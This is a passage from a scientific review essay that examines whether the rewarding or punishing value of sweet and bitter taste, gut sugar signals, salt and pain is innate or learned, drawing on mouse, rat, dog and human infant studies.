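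Zhang, Hoon and colleagues (2003), in *Coding of Sweet, Bitter, and Umami Tastes*, removed sweet and bitter taste together in mice by disabling the gene for TRPM5, a channel that sweet, bitter and umami cells all need to pass on their signal. In recordings from the nerves of the tongue (5 mice), responses to these tastes almost disappeared, while responses to salt and acid stayed normal. In licking tests (8 mice), the knockouts treated sugar and quinine like water. Disabling PLCβ2, an enzyme in the same pathway, had nearly the same effect. When Zhang and colleagues then restored PLCβ2 only in the bitter cells, the mice could taste bitter things again but not sweet ones, so the two tastes use separate cells.

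All this concerns only detection, the first of the four questions.

Mueller and colleagues (2005) gave mice a human bitter receptor for a compound that mice normally ignore. Mice with the receptor in their bitter cells avoided the compound, while mice with it in their sweet cells were strongly attracted to it. When the researchers put a receptor unrelated to taste in the bitter cells, the mice avoided the chemical that activated it. So whether a mouse approaches or avoids a compound depends on which cells the compound activates, as we would expect if Rolls is right about dedicated pathways.

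The swap in Mueller's mice shows that a taste's value depends on the pathway it activates, but not whether that value is innate or learned. The mice had been using their sweet cells since their first drink of milk. If they had learned that activity in those cells leads to nourishment, they would have liked anything that activated them, including a bitter compound.

### Mice that had never tasted sweet or bitter

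Peng, Gillis-Smith and colleagues (2015), in *Sweet and bitter taste in the brain of awake behaving animals*, dealt with this problem by stimulating the taste cortex of mice directly rather than through the tongue. Earlier imaging had suggested that one patch of this cortex responds to sweet tastes and another, about 2 millimetres away, to bitter ones. Peng and colleagues used a virus to put a light-sensitive protein into the neurons of one patch or the other, so that a laser could make them fire.

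Ordinary mice behaved as if the light were a taste. Thirsty mice nearly stopped licking water when the laser activated the bitter patch (34 mice). With a strong laser, some of them gagged and tried to clean their mouths. Mice that weren't very thirsty licked water much more when their licks activated the sweet patch (31 mice). Activating the sweet patch could also get mice to drink quinine, which is bitter.

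The same laboratory then repeated the licking tests in TRPM5 knockouts, which had never been able to taste sweet or bitter. Activating the bitter patch suppressed licking in 9 knockouts, and activating the sweet patch increased it in 10. The knockouts are therefore unlikely to have learned these responses.

The groups were small and the researchers knew which group each mouse was in, although a computer counted the licks. TRPM5 knockouts also may not be completely taste-blind. Damak and colleagues reported in 2006 that a separately made line still responded to some sweet and bitter compounds. Peng and colleagues tested 10 of their own knockouts and found no difference between their licking for water and for sweet or bitter solutions, which suggests but does not prove that these mice could not taste the solutions.

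A bigger limitation is that licking is to a mouse roughly what sucking is to a baby. An inherited link from the sweet patch to licking, and from the bitter patch to stopping, could produce the knockouts' results without either taste being a goal. Peng and colleagues also ran a test that didn't measure licking. They put mice in a two-chamber box and switched on the laser whenever a mouse was in one of the chambers. After about a week, they turned the laser off and measured where the mice spent their time. Thirteen mice preferred the chamber where the laser had activated the sweet patch, and 15 avoided the one where it had activated the bitter patch. When they moved the laser to the other chamber, the mice they retested (6 for sweet and 4 for bitter) reversed their preferences. Since the laser was off during the tests, it can't have been triggering a reflex at the time. But these were all ordinary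 mice that could have tasted sweet things before, so the best evidence that the taste is a goal comes from different animals than the best evidence that its value is unlearned.

### The dispute over the taste map

Chen, Kogan and Fontanini (2021) reject the map of the cortex that Peng and colleagues relied on. They recorded from neurons in the taste cortex of alert mice licking different solutions. The neurons that responded to each taste were scattered across the area, with no sign of clusters, and some responded to several tastes.

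If this is right, the laser activated a mixture of neurons in each place rather than a sweet field or a bitter field. That would not explain why stimulating the two places had opposite effects, even in mice that had never tasted anything sweet or bitter. The two places may differ in where their neurons send signals rather than in which tastes the neurons respond to. In that case, the experiment would still show an unlearned attraction and an unlearned aversion, but it would be less clear that these are responses to sweetness and bitterness.

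One result from Peng and colleagues makes this less of a worry. They trained 8 ordinary mice to lick after tasting either quinine or weak salt, and to hold back after tasting something sweet. Mice like weak salt and dislike quinine, so they couldn't solve the task by sorting pleasant tastes from unpleasant ones. When the laser activated the sweet patch while a mouse was tasting salt, the mouse held back, so it apparently tasted something sweet rather than just something pleasant. Silencing the sweet patch with a drug also impaired mice's recognition of sweet tastes but not bitter ones, and silencing the bitter patch did the opposite (8 mice each). The dispute about the map is unresolved, but it is more about how the brain arranges taste than about whether the value of taste is innate.

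### Other species

Newborn animals of other species react similarly to tastes. In *Behavioral displays to gustatory stimuli in newborn rat pups*, judges who did not know which liquid each pup had been given agreed that some movements of the 90 pups went with particular tastes. Ganchrow, Oppenheimer and Steiner used a similar method with 33 rabbits less than a day old in *Behavioural displays to gustatory stimuli in newborn rabbit pups*. Steiner and colleagues (2001) compared human newborns with eleven other primate species and found similar reactions, including gapes at bitter tastes. This suggests that these facial reactions evolved long ago. It is weaker evidence that liking sweetness is unlearned, because every young primate drinks sweet milk.

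Cats are indifferent to sugar, and they can't build a sweet receptor because their gene for the T1R2 protein is broken. Drinking sweet milk as kittens doesn't give them a taste for sugar. Birds lack T1R2, and chickens show little interest in sugar. Hummingbirds, which live largely on nectar, can detect sugar because their umami receptor has changed to respond to it. If the cells carrying that receptor were already connected to acceptance in the hummingbirds' ancestors, natural selection did much the same thing as Mueller and colleagues, changing what the cells detect and therefore what the animal is attracted to.

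### How experience changes the value

The innate value of a taste can change with experience. Rolls calls taste gene-specified, but in the same paper describes how animals relearn its value. In the most dramatic case, a rat falls ill after eating and then avoids the taste, even if the illness comes hours after the meal.

The best human evidence that early experience changes which tastes babies accept comes from hydrolysed formula, which doctors often recommend for babies who can't tolerate cow's milk. Manufacturers break its milk proteins into small pieces, which makes it taste much more bitter, sour and savoury than ordinary formula. Mennella, Griffin and Beauchamp (2004) randomly assigned babies to different formulas for their first seven months. At the end, babies who had never had hydrolysed formula rejected it, while those who had been raised on it drank it readily.

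Mennella, Forestell and colleagues (2009) tested whether these babies had got used only to their formula or would also accept other foods with similar tastes. They gave 4- to 9-month-olds cereals flavoured to taste sweet, salty, bitter, savoury or sour. Babies on hydrolysed formula ate more of the bitter, sour and savoury cereals than babies on breast milk or ordinary formula. None of the babies on hydrolysed formula gaped at the bitter cereal, compared with 38% of the breastfed babies and 25% of those on ordinary formula. The bitterness came from urea, so the babies seem to have generalised from their formula to another bitter food. But they also ate more of the plain cereal, which suggests that some of the difference came from their appetite or their willingness to try cereal at all. The study also compared babies who were already on different milks, so the groups may have differed in other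 ways.

For a baby on hydrolysed formula, bitterness comes before a full stomach several times a day. The baby could be learning that bitterness leads to food, which would give the taste a positive secondary value on top of its negative unlearned one. Or the baby could be getting used to the taste. Another experiment that Forestell and Mennella describe gives some support to the first idea. Babies ate green beans every day for eight days, and some had peaches straight afterwards. Both groups came to eat more beans, but only the babies who had the peaches made fewer faces of distaste. The sweetness of the peaches seems to have made the babies like the beans more, although the peaches' other qualities may have been responsible. Sugar alone is not always enough for this kind of learning. In *The ontogeny of face recognition* (2001), a study of 140 infants, calm 9- and 12-week-olds came to prefer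 a researcher's face only if she gave them sugar solution and also looked into their eyes.

The liking for sweetness itself seems harder to alter. *Sweetness preference and its impact on energy intake and body weight* (Prinz, 2023) reports that early exposure to sweet tastes had no effect on how much sweet food children later accepted in 7 of 10 intervention studies. In another trial, adults who replaced 40% of the energy they got from sugar with other nutrients for three months liked sweet puddings and drinks as much as before. Prinz works for the German Sugar Association, which has an interest in this conclusion, but the count of children's studies comes from an earlier systematic review. If people liked sweetness mainly because they had learned that it signals energy, their past exposure to it would probably matter more, though almost everyone grows up eating sweet food that contains energy.

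### Sour and umami

The evidence that sour taste is an innate punisher is weaker than the evidence for bitter. Newborns squint and purse their lips at citric acid, and they drink less of a weak sugar solution when the acid is added. *The Influence of Taste Liking* notes that acid suppresses sweetness, so they may drink less because the solution tastes less sweet, rather than because it tastes sour. Babies drank as much water with citric acid as without it. By about 18 months, between a fifth and a third of children prefer sweet drinks that are very sour, and these children are more likely to eat fruit.

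The reward from umami seems to depend on other flavours. Newborns relax and suck when they taste soup containing monosodium glutamate, and infants drink more of it than of the same soup without glutamate. But they reject glutamate in water. Rolls reports that adults don't find the taste very pleasant by itself either, but do when it is combined with a savoury smell, such as vegetables. He thinks people learn this combination from foods rich in glutamate, including breast milk. Newborns haven't yet had these foods, so such learning can't explain their response to the soup. Glutamate may make other flavours better without being very rewarding alone.

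### Sweet, bitter and the four questions

| Question | Sweet | Bitter |
|---|---|---|
| Is it detected? | Yes, from birth | Yes, from birth |
| Does it draw a response? | Yes. Newborns relax, suck and drink more | Yes. Newborns gape, but drink less only from about two weeks |
| Does it reinforce an arbitrary action? | Yes in rats, which learn a maze for saccharin. Probably in newborns | Probably. Mice learn to avoid a place where they had the laser version of it |
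| Does it do so without prior learning? | Very probably, from knockout mice that licked more | Very probably, from knockout mice that stopped licking |

The last row is an inference from two sets of results, because none of these experiments tested whether a mouse with no experience of sweetness would learn an arbitrary action to get it. A direct test would be to give TRPM5 knockouts a lever that activates the sweet patch and see whether they learn to press it. It would be surprising if they didn't, because ordinary mice value the laser stimulation and knockouts respond to it in the same way when they lick.

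Schultz suggested that sweetness is partly a learned signal for sugar in the blood. This now seems to explain how the value of sweetness grows rather than where it starts, because the knockout animals licked more for the laser even though they had never tasted sweetness and no sugar followed. Sugar's effects after swallowing clearly have value too, since animals can learn to prefer sugar that they cannot taste.

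## Sugar after swallowing, salt and water

When a hungry animal eats something sweet, it gets a pleasant taste at once and a supply of sugar a few minutes later. Psychologists have long argued over which of these is the reward. Clark Hull proposed in 1943 that events reinforce an action by reducing a need, which he called a drive. On this theory, a rat works for food because food relieves its hunger, and the taste has value only because relief has regularly followed it.

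Sheffield and Roby's rats learned a maze for saccharin, which supplies no energy. This is a problem for Hull's view that a reward must reduce a need. Hungry rats also kept working for saccharin, although a secondary reinforcer usually loses its power when nothing follows it. It is therefore unlikely that saccharin was rewarding only because the rats had learned from their mothers' milk to associate sweetness with nourishment. So a reward does not have to reduce a need, but these results don't show whether the effects of food after swallowing are also rewarding in their own right.

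### Sugar that a mouse cannot taste

To separate sugar's taste from its effects after swallowing, de Araujo, Oliveira-Maia and colleagues (2008) used TRPM5 knockout mice, which cannot taste sweetness. Scitizen's *Food Reward in the Absence of Taste Receptor Signaling* (2008) describes the procedure. In daily half-hour sessions, each mouse got sugar solution on one side of its cage on some days and water on the other side on the days between. The knockouts drank equal amounts of both at first, but over the following days they came to drink more on the sugar side. When both bottles finally held water, they drank almost entirely from the side where the sugar had been. Sucralose, a sweetener without calories, had no such effect on them, though ordinary mice drank it eagerly. Dopamine release rose with either substance in ordinary mice, but only with sugar in the knockouts.

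The result seems to hold up, although the effect may be smaller. In *Hypothalamic melanin concentrating hormone neurons communicate the nutrient value of sugar*, two groups of sweet-blind mice did 70% and 79% of their drinking on the side where sugar had been.

de Araujo and colleagues concluded that the mice were responding to calories. Tan, Sisti and colleagues (2020), in *The Gut-Brain Axis Mediates Sugar Preference*, found something narrower. They let mice choose between glucose and an artificial sweetener, at strengths the mice found about equally attractive. Within 48 hours the mice were drinking almost nothing but glucose, and sweet-blind mice made the same switch. So did mice offered a modified glucose that the body cannot use for energy. Fructose does provide energy, but it did not produce a preference. The mice must therefore have been detecting the glucose molecule rather than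 its calories. This could also explain the earlier experiment, because table sugar breaks down into glucose and fructose in the gut.

The signal travels along the vagus nerve, which connects the gut to the brainstem. SGLT1, a protein in the gut wall, carries glucose and the modified glucose, but not fructose. When Tan and colleagues blocked it with a drug, most of the nerve's response to glucose disappeared. Cutting the nerve abolished the response in the brainstem. When they used a toxin to silence the brainstem neurons that glucose activates, the mice still preferred both glucose and sweetener to water, but never came to prefer glucose to the sweetener.

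Sugar's taste still rewarded the silenced mice, but sugar in the gut did not, and the reverse was true of the sweet-blind mice. This is good evidence that sugar is rewarding in two separate ways.

The gut signal can also give value to a flavour. Tan and colleagues offered 8 mice a choice of grape and cherry drinks, one much sweeter than the other. The mice took only 18% of their drink from the less sweet one. The researchers had engineered the mice's sugar-sensing brainstem neurons so that a drug would switch them on, and for the next two days they added this drug to the less sweet drink. Afterwards the mice took 61% from that drink, while mice without the engineered neurons barely changed their preference. In this report's terms, the flavour had become a secondary reinforcer, and activity in the gut pathway was the reinforcer that trained it. *Gut–brain circuits for fat preference* reports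 a similar switch from sweetener to fat. Mice also came to prefer fat to sugar with the same number of calories, so calories do not explain this preference either.

An animal with such a system can learn to like whatever flavours accompany sugar and fat where it lives, so it does not need an inherited liking for each nutritious food. Rolls's table lists sweet taste but not nutrients in the gut, so on this evidence it omits a reward that may account for many ordinary food preferences.

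### Will an animal work for food in the stomach?

Preferring a flavour differs from working for the gut signal itself. *Garvin L. Holman and Post-Oral Flavor Preference Conditioning* (Sclafani, 2016) recounts how Holman tested in 1968 whether rats would work for that signal. Earlier researchers had reported that rats would press a bar to have food pumped straight into their stomachs. Holman found that they did so when the food was cold and went through a tube in the nose, which cooled the throat. When the food was warm, or the tube bypassed the throat, most rats stopped pressing. The few that continued were licking and gnawing the bar, and none pressed for food when the bar retracted before they could chew it. Rats would, however, press for stomach food accompanied by a weak saccharin solution, which they would not press for on its own. Holman concluded that food in the stomach reinforces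 pressing only indirectly, by making sensations in the mouth more rewarding.

The rats did learn to prefer flavours that were followed by food in the stomach. Holman gave hungry rats one flavour followed by food in the stomach and another followed by water, and the first later made up about 65% of what they drank. In 1988 Sclafani and Nissenbaum infused starch while rats with unlimited chow drank, and produced a preference of 96%. The preference lasted through tests of up to 40 days without starch. These rats had no obvious need that the starch could reduce, which is another difficulty for Hull's theory.

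Newer work suggests that Holman's conclusion was too strong, at least for mice. *Learning of food preferences*, a 2021 review, describes an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues in which mice pressed a lever for sugar delivered to the stomach. Cutting a branch of the vagus nerve reduced the pressing but did not stop it. *Gut-to-brain interoceptive pathways in emotion-related behaviors* (2026) describes mice that worked to switch on a light that activated the vagal neurons serving the upper gut. They did so only when the light activated neurons on the right side of the body, where the stimulation also increased dopamine signalling. No food was involved, so the taste or temperature of food cannot explain the behaviour.

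It is harder to show that the gut signal's value is unlearned. All these mice had drunk milk, and milk sugar contains glucose, so activity in the pathway had preceded nourishment since birth. The mice could therefore have learned to value the signal because energy followed it, an objection that can also be raised about sweetness. Mice came to prefer the modified glucose although it gave them no energy, which makes this less likely, but 48 hours may be too short for a long-established association to fade. Nobody seems to have run the gut equivalent of the taste knockout experiment, using animals whose gut pathway had never been active. The gut signal is probably a primary reinforcer, but the evidence is weaker than it is for sweetness.

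### Salt and the first experience of needing it

Animals need sodium, and no other mineral can replace it. Rats that have enough sodium avoid very salty water, but they drink it eagerly after losing sodium. In 1969, the physiological psychologist George Wolf used three experiments to argue that this appetite is innate. *George Wolf and Innate Mechanisms of Sodium Appetite* (Spector, 2015) describes these experiments.

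Handal gave sodium-depleted rats their first taste of a salt solution. The rats licked it vigorously within seconds, even at concentrations rats normally avoid. They did the same for sodium bicarbonate but drank very little potassium chloride or calcium chloride. They responded too quickly to have learned that the drink was helping them.

Licking could be a reflex, so Quartermain, Miller and Wolf tested an arbitrary action. They trained rats to press a bar for water, depleted them of sodium, and then switched the water to a weak salt solution. The depleted rats pressed at very high rates, and the more sodium they lacked, the more they pressed. They were pressing more than other rats within ten minutes, before they could have swallowed enough to correct the deficit.

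In the third experiment, by Krieckhaus and Wolf (1968), rats learned about salt before they needed it. Thirsty rats with normal sodium levels pressed a lever for water or for one of several salt solutions. The experimenters then depleted them of sodium, gave them free access to water, and tested them with a lever that no longer delivered anything. Rats that had earned a sodium salt pressed two to three times as often as rats that had earned water, potassium or calcium. A group trained with table salt but not depleted pressed no more than the rats without sodium training. The rats had evidently learned to associate the lever, or at least the box, with sodium, and this began to affect their behaviour when they first ran short of it.

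Even so, the salty drink had quenched the rats' thirst during training. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, made sure that their rats had only unpleasant experiences with salt. Whenever a particular metal lever slid out of the wall, they squirted a solution about three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth. A different lever preceded sugar solution, and a third preceded nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away from the salt lever when it appeared, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

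The researchers then injected two drugs that mimic the body's signals of sodium loss, which these rats had never experienced. The next day they presented the levers without any squirts. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went to it, sniffed it, grasped it and nibbled it. Their behaviour towards the sugar lever and the neutral lever did not change, so the drugs had not simply made them more active. Once their sodium levels had recovered, the salt lever attracted them much less.

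This result is hard to explain with a common kind of learning theory, in which a cue carries a stored value that changes only when new outcomes arrive, because the salt lever's stored value would still have been negative. Dayan and Berridge (2014) argue in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* that the lever must have called up the salty taste itself, which the brain then valued according to the rat's new condition. The rats can't have learned that salt was good from the earlier squirts, which taught them only what the lever predicted.

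Approaching and nibbling are not arbitrary actions, and pressing the lever had never delivered salt. But together with the bar pressing in Quartermain's experiment, the result makes salt one of the strongest candidates on Rolls's list.

*Aldosterone-elicited sodium appetite* is the one piece of contrary evidence. It reports on rats that had salt solution available from birth. Aldosterone, a hormone the body releases when sodium is low, makes ordinary rats drink more salt solution, but it had no such effect on these rats unless they had first spent some time without the solution. The paper suggests that rats normally learn to connect high aldosterone with taking in sodium. If so, the rats in the other experiments could have learned this during small, unnoticed shortages. However, the injected rats were not short of sodium, and their blood sodium rose slightly. The study is better evidence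 that experience affects the response to aldosterone than that rats have to learn to want salt when they have lost a lot of it.

### Salt in human infants

Newborn humans seem indifferent to salt. Rosenstein and Oster found no distinctive facial expression for it, and newborns drink as much of a weak sugar solution with salt as without. Forestell and Mennella report that babies prefer salty solutions by about six months and attribute the early indifference to a still-maturing sense of salt taste.

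If they are right, newborns fail the first of the four questions, and we can't infer from their indifference whether the value of salt is learned. But the fact that the preference appears late isn't evidence for maturation either, since a six-month-old has had half a year to learn it. We would need to know what the babies had eaten, and whether those who had tasted little salt came to like it at the same age.

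Experience before birth may also affect how infants respond to salt. In another study that Forestell and Mennella describe, infants whose mothers had been dehydrated by morning sickness made fewer negative faces at salt than other infants. The infants need not have learned this response, because a shortage of fluid and salt in the womb could have directly altered their developing appetite.

The six-month-olds' preference also fits poorly with Rolls's table, which lists salt as a reward "in salt deficiency", because healthy babies presumably have enough sodium. Either humans find moderate saltiness rewarding without any deficit, or they have learned to like it, and we cannot determine which from the rat experiments.

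### Learning what hunger and thirst are for

The salt experiments suggest that a bodily need can immediately make whatever meets it valuable, but work on hunger and thirst suggests otherwise. Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, who study goal-directed action in rats, argue that an animal has to eat a food in a given state to learn how much it is worth in that state. They call this incentive learning.

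The forum post *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* describes an experiment with rats and sugar water. Sugar water is especially good for a thirsty rat because it supplies water as well as sugar, but rats that had never drunk it while thirsty behaved as if they did not know this. Similarly, a rat that has learned to press a lever for a food while full may not press harder when hungry unless it has previously eaten that food while hungry.

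Krieckhaus and Wolf's rats may have pressed more, without having tasted salt while depleted, partly because a bodily state can affect an action in two ways. Dickinson and Balleine (1994) describe one of these in *Motivational Control of Goal-Directed Action*, a Pavlovian association between the surroundings and the reward. The box in which the rats had received sodium may have become exciting once they lacked it, and the excitement may have increased whatever they had learned to do there. The rats would not have needed to reason that pressing gets salt and that salt is now worth having. Dayan and Berridge draw a similar distinction, suggesting that cues can change in value at once, while deliberate actions may not change until the animal has tasted the outcome again.

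On this account, salt-depleted rats are still drawn to places and objects they associate with salt, even if they have never found salt good before. *A latent cue preference based on sodium depletion in rats* is consistent with this. Rats drank salt solution in one compartment and water in another, and those deprived of sodium later preferred the salt compartment when both were empty. The account drops the assumption that a rat lacking salt also knows, without further experience, which actions are worth performing.

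Hall, Arnold and Myers (2000) reared rats on a liquid diet, which met their need for both food and fluid, and found that these rats had to learn to drink water when dehydrated. *What Can Different Brains Do with Reward?* cites this work to support its view that animals must learn the sensory properties of rewards. If the finding holds for rats in general, even the seemingly basic link between dehydration and drinking water is partly learned.

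The finding does not show that the value of water is learned. To learn that water is good when it is dehydrated, a rat must find something about drinking better then than at other times. Rolls holds that the taste of water becomes rewarding when the body is short of fluid, and this could be true of the first mouthful even if the rat did not know beforehand that it wanted water. Similarly, a hungry rat could find food more rewarding as soon as it eats, without having learned to, and this experience would teach it to seek food the next time it is hungry.

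If the challenge is right, the innate parts are the value of certain tastes and gut signals when they arrive, the way bodily states raise or lower that value, and a readiness to learn from the result. Genes could still specify what is rewarding to a hungry or thirsty animal, but the animal would have to learn from experience to foresee those rewards and to know what to look for. This would substantially change Rolls's picture, in which motivation is the state of an animal working for a goal it has not yet reached.

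Salt may be an exception because opportunities to learn about it are rarer. A young rat gets hungry every day, but a laboratory rat may never run short of sodium, and a wild one that does may not have time to sample everything nearby. This explanation is a guess about what would have been useful, and no experiment here tests it. Human babies live for months on milk, which is both food and drink. In this respect they resemble Hall's rats, and they too may have to learn to want water when they are thirsty.

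## Pain

A thirsty rat may have to learn that water is what it needs, but nobody seems to need lessons in finding a burn unpleasant. Pain is probably the example of an innate punisher that most people would give first, and Rolls puts it in his table without comment. The word covers several things, though, which usually happen together:

- Receptors and nerves detect damage to the body, or something that is about to cause damage. Physiologists call this nociception.
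- The hand or foot jerks away, which is the withdrawal reflex.
- The person feels something unpleasant.
- The person learns not to repeat whatever brought this on, or learns an action that ends it.

Pain is a punisher only if an animal can learn from it to do less of whatever led to it. In principle, a mouse could detect a pinprick and jerk its paw back every time without minding the pinprick or learning anything from it.

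### Pain that does not bother people

Some people with brain damage can feel a painful stimulus but don't respond to it as other people would. Neurologists call this condition pain asymbolia. Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described a few patients who had it, with damage towards the side and back of the brain. Later cases confirmed the condition, but those patients usually also failed to respond to other threats, such as verbal threats and threatening gestures. They may therefore have had trouble recognising danger of any kind, rather than finding pain unpleasant.

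Surgeons produced something similar when they cut connections in the frontal lobes of patients with incurable pain. Melzack (1954) reviews these operations in *The Effects of Early Experience on the Emotional Responses to Pain*. Before surgery, patients spoke of "suffering" or "anguish" rather than just pain. Afterwards, most said the pain had gone, but some admitted they still had it and said "it does not bother them". The operation seemed to change their emotional state much more than the level at which they noticed pain, and morphine had a similar effect.

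In rare cases, people with damage to the basolateral amygdala, a region deep in the temporal lobe, can detect painful stimuli and tell them apart but don't find them unpleasant or feel an urge to avoid them. Damage to the somatosensory cortex, which processes touch, makes people worse at saying where a pain is and how strong it is, but they dislike it as much as before. So the brain seems to process the unpleasantness of pain at least partly separately from its location and strength.

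Corder, Ahanonu and colleagues (2018), in *An amygdalar neural ensemble that encodes the unpleasantness of pain*, looked in mice for the cells that make pain unpleasant. They fixed miniature microscopes to the heads of 9 mice and watched neurons in the basolateral amygdala while applying painful heat, painful cold and pinpricks to a hind paw. About a quarter of the active neurons responded to at least one of these stimuli. Many also responded to other unpleasant things, such as a bitter taste or a puff of air in the face, but about 6% of all the neurons responded only to the painful stimuli.

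The researchers then gave other mice a receptor that let a drug silence whichever of these neurons a pinprick had activated. With the neurons silent, the mice still noticed a pinprick and pulled the paw away, but they paid less attention to the paw afterwards and made fewer attempts to escape. The researchers also put mice on a track that was painfully cold at one end and painfully hot at the other. Six mice with working neurons soon learned to stay away from the ends, but seven with silenced neurons kept going back and stayed longer each time. The mice given the drug still avoided the exposed parts of a maze and preferred sugar solution to water, so it had not made them indifferent to everything.

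This comes close to showing that animals can detect a painful stimulus and respond to it reflexively even when it no longer punishes them. The track is an imperfect test because moving away from heat might be a fixed response. A lever that turned off the heat would have been more convincing. The claim that the mice with silenced neurons no longer felt anything unpleasant is also an inference, though a reasonable one given the human patients. The basolateral amygdala may also process more than unpleasantness. Meng, Yue and colleagues (2022) report in *Distinct basolateral amygdala excitatory inputs mediate the somatosensory and aversive-affective components* that it receives separate inputs for the sensory and unpleasant sides of pain.

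### People born without pain

A few people never feel pain from injuries. In 2006 James Cox and colleagues studied families from northern Pakistan and traced one inherited form of this condition to SCN9A, the gene for a sodium channel called Nav1.7, which pain-sensing neurons need to pass on their signals. They had heard of a boy there who put knives through his arms and walked on burning coals in street performances, but he died at about 14, after jumping off a roof, before they could examine him. His relatives with the condition had two faulty copies of the gene. Cox, Sheynin and colleagues (2010) reported further mutations of SCN9A in *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain*. Mutations that make the channel overactive cause pain instead. *Co‐Occurrence of SCN9A and PRRT2 Variants in a Patient* describes disorders of this kind, including one in which warmth or exercise brings on burning pain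 in the feet.

Other species also need the channel to feel pain. Mice that lack it in every tissue normally die soon after birth, perhaps because they can't smell and so don't feed. In 2014 Gingras and colleagues kept some alive by hand-feeding them and found that they didn't react to painful heat, pressure or chemicals. *SCN9A variant in a family of mixed breed dogs* describes two littermates that didn't react to painful stimuli and had fractures and burns.

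Children with the condition have similar injuries. *A novel SCN9A splicing mutation in a compound heterozygous girl* lists bitten tongues and fingers, bruises, broken bones and repeated burns, and says that these help shorten affected children's lives. Children with a faulty SCN9A have normal touch, so they can feel their teeth on their tongues. They also have to live with the wound afterwards, but this doesn't reliably stop them from biting. Damage to the body seems to be a poor punisher by itself, and children seem to learn to stop from the pain that usually comes with it.

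People can also learn to avoid injury without pain. Melzack cites 1950 work by McMurray reporting that people who can't feel pain learn to avoid physical damage almost as well as everyone else. This is hard to reconcile with the list of injuries, but they could both be true at different ages. An adult who has heard that stoves are dangerous, or has seen the blisters, can follow that rule, but a baby with new teeth can't. Pain is most useful where there is no warning to follow, or where nobody would think to give one.

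The mutation itself doesn't show that the badness of pain is unlearned, because it only prevents detection, as the loss of a taste receptor does.

One patient provides better evidence. *Case Report*, an article on nerve pain in someone born insensitive to pain, describes a 37-year-old woman with faults in the gene SCN9A who had burned herself, broken bones and injured her tongue and eyes in childhood without feeling pain. After giving birth, she developed symptoms of the kind caused by damaged nerves, which she readily calls pain. If she found this pain unpleasant from the start, she can't have learned to do so from earlier injuries, because none of them had hurt. However, she had heard about pain all her life, and she is only one person. The report also includes no test of whether the pain could punish an action.

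### Newborns' brains and newborns' faces

Doctors long believed that newborns' responses to injury were only reflexes. In the 1980s surgeons still routinely operated on babies who had been given drugs to paralyse them but not adequate pain relief. For *fMRI reveals neural activity overlap between adult and infant pain* (2015), Goksan, Hartley and colleagues scanned the brains of 10 healthy babies, 3 days old on average, and 10 adults while pressing a blunt pin against the foot. They used less force on the babies to avoid harming them.

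The babies pulled their legs away at every strength. The adults never did, although they reported pain. The reflex can occur without pain, and the adults' results show that the reverse is also possible. Of the 20 brain regions active in the adults, 18 were also active in the babies. The babies also seemed more sensitive. A force of 128 millinewtons activated 14% of the baby brain but less than 1% of the adult brain.

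Goksan and colleagues conclude that babies probably experience pain much as adults do, though they accept that babies may not experience every unpleasant quality that adults do. The two regions that did not respond in the babies were the amygdala and the orbitofrontal cortex. The amygdala contains the cells that Corder and colleagues silenced to stop mice avoiding pain, and Rolls thinks the orbitofrontal cortex represents the value of rewards and punishers. Missing responses in these two regions therefore cast more doubt on whether pain is bad for newborns than missing responses elsewhere would. However, the babies' anterior cingulate cortex did respond, and activity there varies with how unpleasant adults find a pain. The study scanned only 10 babies, so it could also have missed a weak response in a region as small as the amygdala.

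Later work has not settled the question. A 2021 article, *Functional and diffusion MRI reveal the neurophysiological basis*, compared newborns' brain responses with activity patterns from studies of adults. The newborns showed the adult patterns for "pain" and "nociceptive", including one that predicts how intense adults say a pain is, but not the patterns for "unpleasant" or "salience". Jones, Batalle and colleagues (2025), in *Differential maturation of the brain networks*, studied how strongly the relevant regions were connected in 372 newborns, many of them premature. Connections reached adult levels in the sensory network 34 to 36 weeks after the start of the mother's last period, and in the emotional network at 36 to 38 weeks. The network for evaluating pain was still immature at full term. Babies born at full term therefore seem to have the connections for finding pain unpleasant,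 but those born very early may not. However, the babies were asleep during the scans and nothing was hurting them, so this is evidence about what their brains could do rather than what they felt.

Babies can't describe their pain, so hospitals usually judge it from behaviour, especially facial expression, and from signs such as heart rate. By these measures, a little sugar solution before an injection or blood test relieves pain well. *The influence of skin-to-skin contact on Cortical Activity during Painful procedures* reports that systematic reviews find sweet solutions among the most effective ways to reduce premature babies' pain, but that researchers know little about how they affect the brain.

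Rebeccah Slater and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial in 2010. They gave babies who needed a heel prick for a blood test half a millilitre of either sugar solution or water two minutes beforehand, and recorded the brain's response to the prick with electrodes on the scalp. Seven of the 20 babies given sugar did not change expression, compared with none of the 24 given water, and the average score on a standard pain scale was 5.8 with sugar and 8.5 with water. But the brain response and the withdrawal reflex were no smaller with sugar.

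Slater and colleagues concluded that sugar might not relieve pain. That is a sensible warning to hospitals, but their result has other possible explanations. The response recorded at the scalp might reflect detection of the prick, and sugar might make the prick less unpleasant without affecting detection, as silencing the amygdala cells did in mice. The sweetness might also have offset some of the pain. Choosing between these explanations would require knowing whether the electrodes recorded the unpleasantness of the prick or only its detection.

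A calm face is poor evidence that nothing bad is happening to a baby, since Slater's babies show that a strong signal can reach the brain without changing the face. Steiner's newborns without a forebrain had already shown that a baby may grimace without having a goal. It is therefore risky to infer the value of a stimulus from the face alone.

### Dogs that put their noses in the fire

Melzack wanted to know whether animals need ordinary experience of pain to respond to it normally. He reared Scottish terriers alone until they were about eight months old, in cages with padded edges that they could not see out of. His 1957 paper with T. H. Scott is the best-known account of these dogs. Melzack, Parchesky and colleagues report in *Neuropsychological Effects of Early Sensory Restriction* that an experimenter touched ten of the dogs on the nose with a burning match. Seven made no attempt to escape,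 apart from reflexive movements, and three of those repeatedly poked their noses back into the flame and sniffed at it. They reacted to needle jabs in much the same way. One dog hit its head on low water pipes more than 30 times in an hour without any sign of pain.

Evidence from two of the dogs, Sandy and Clipper, casts doubt on the first impression that these dogs had the reflex but had never learned that burns are bad. If that impression were correct, it would be a serious problem for the view that pain is an innate punisher.

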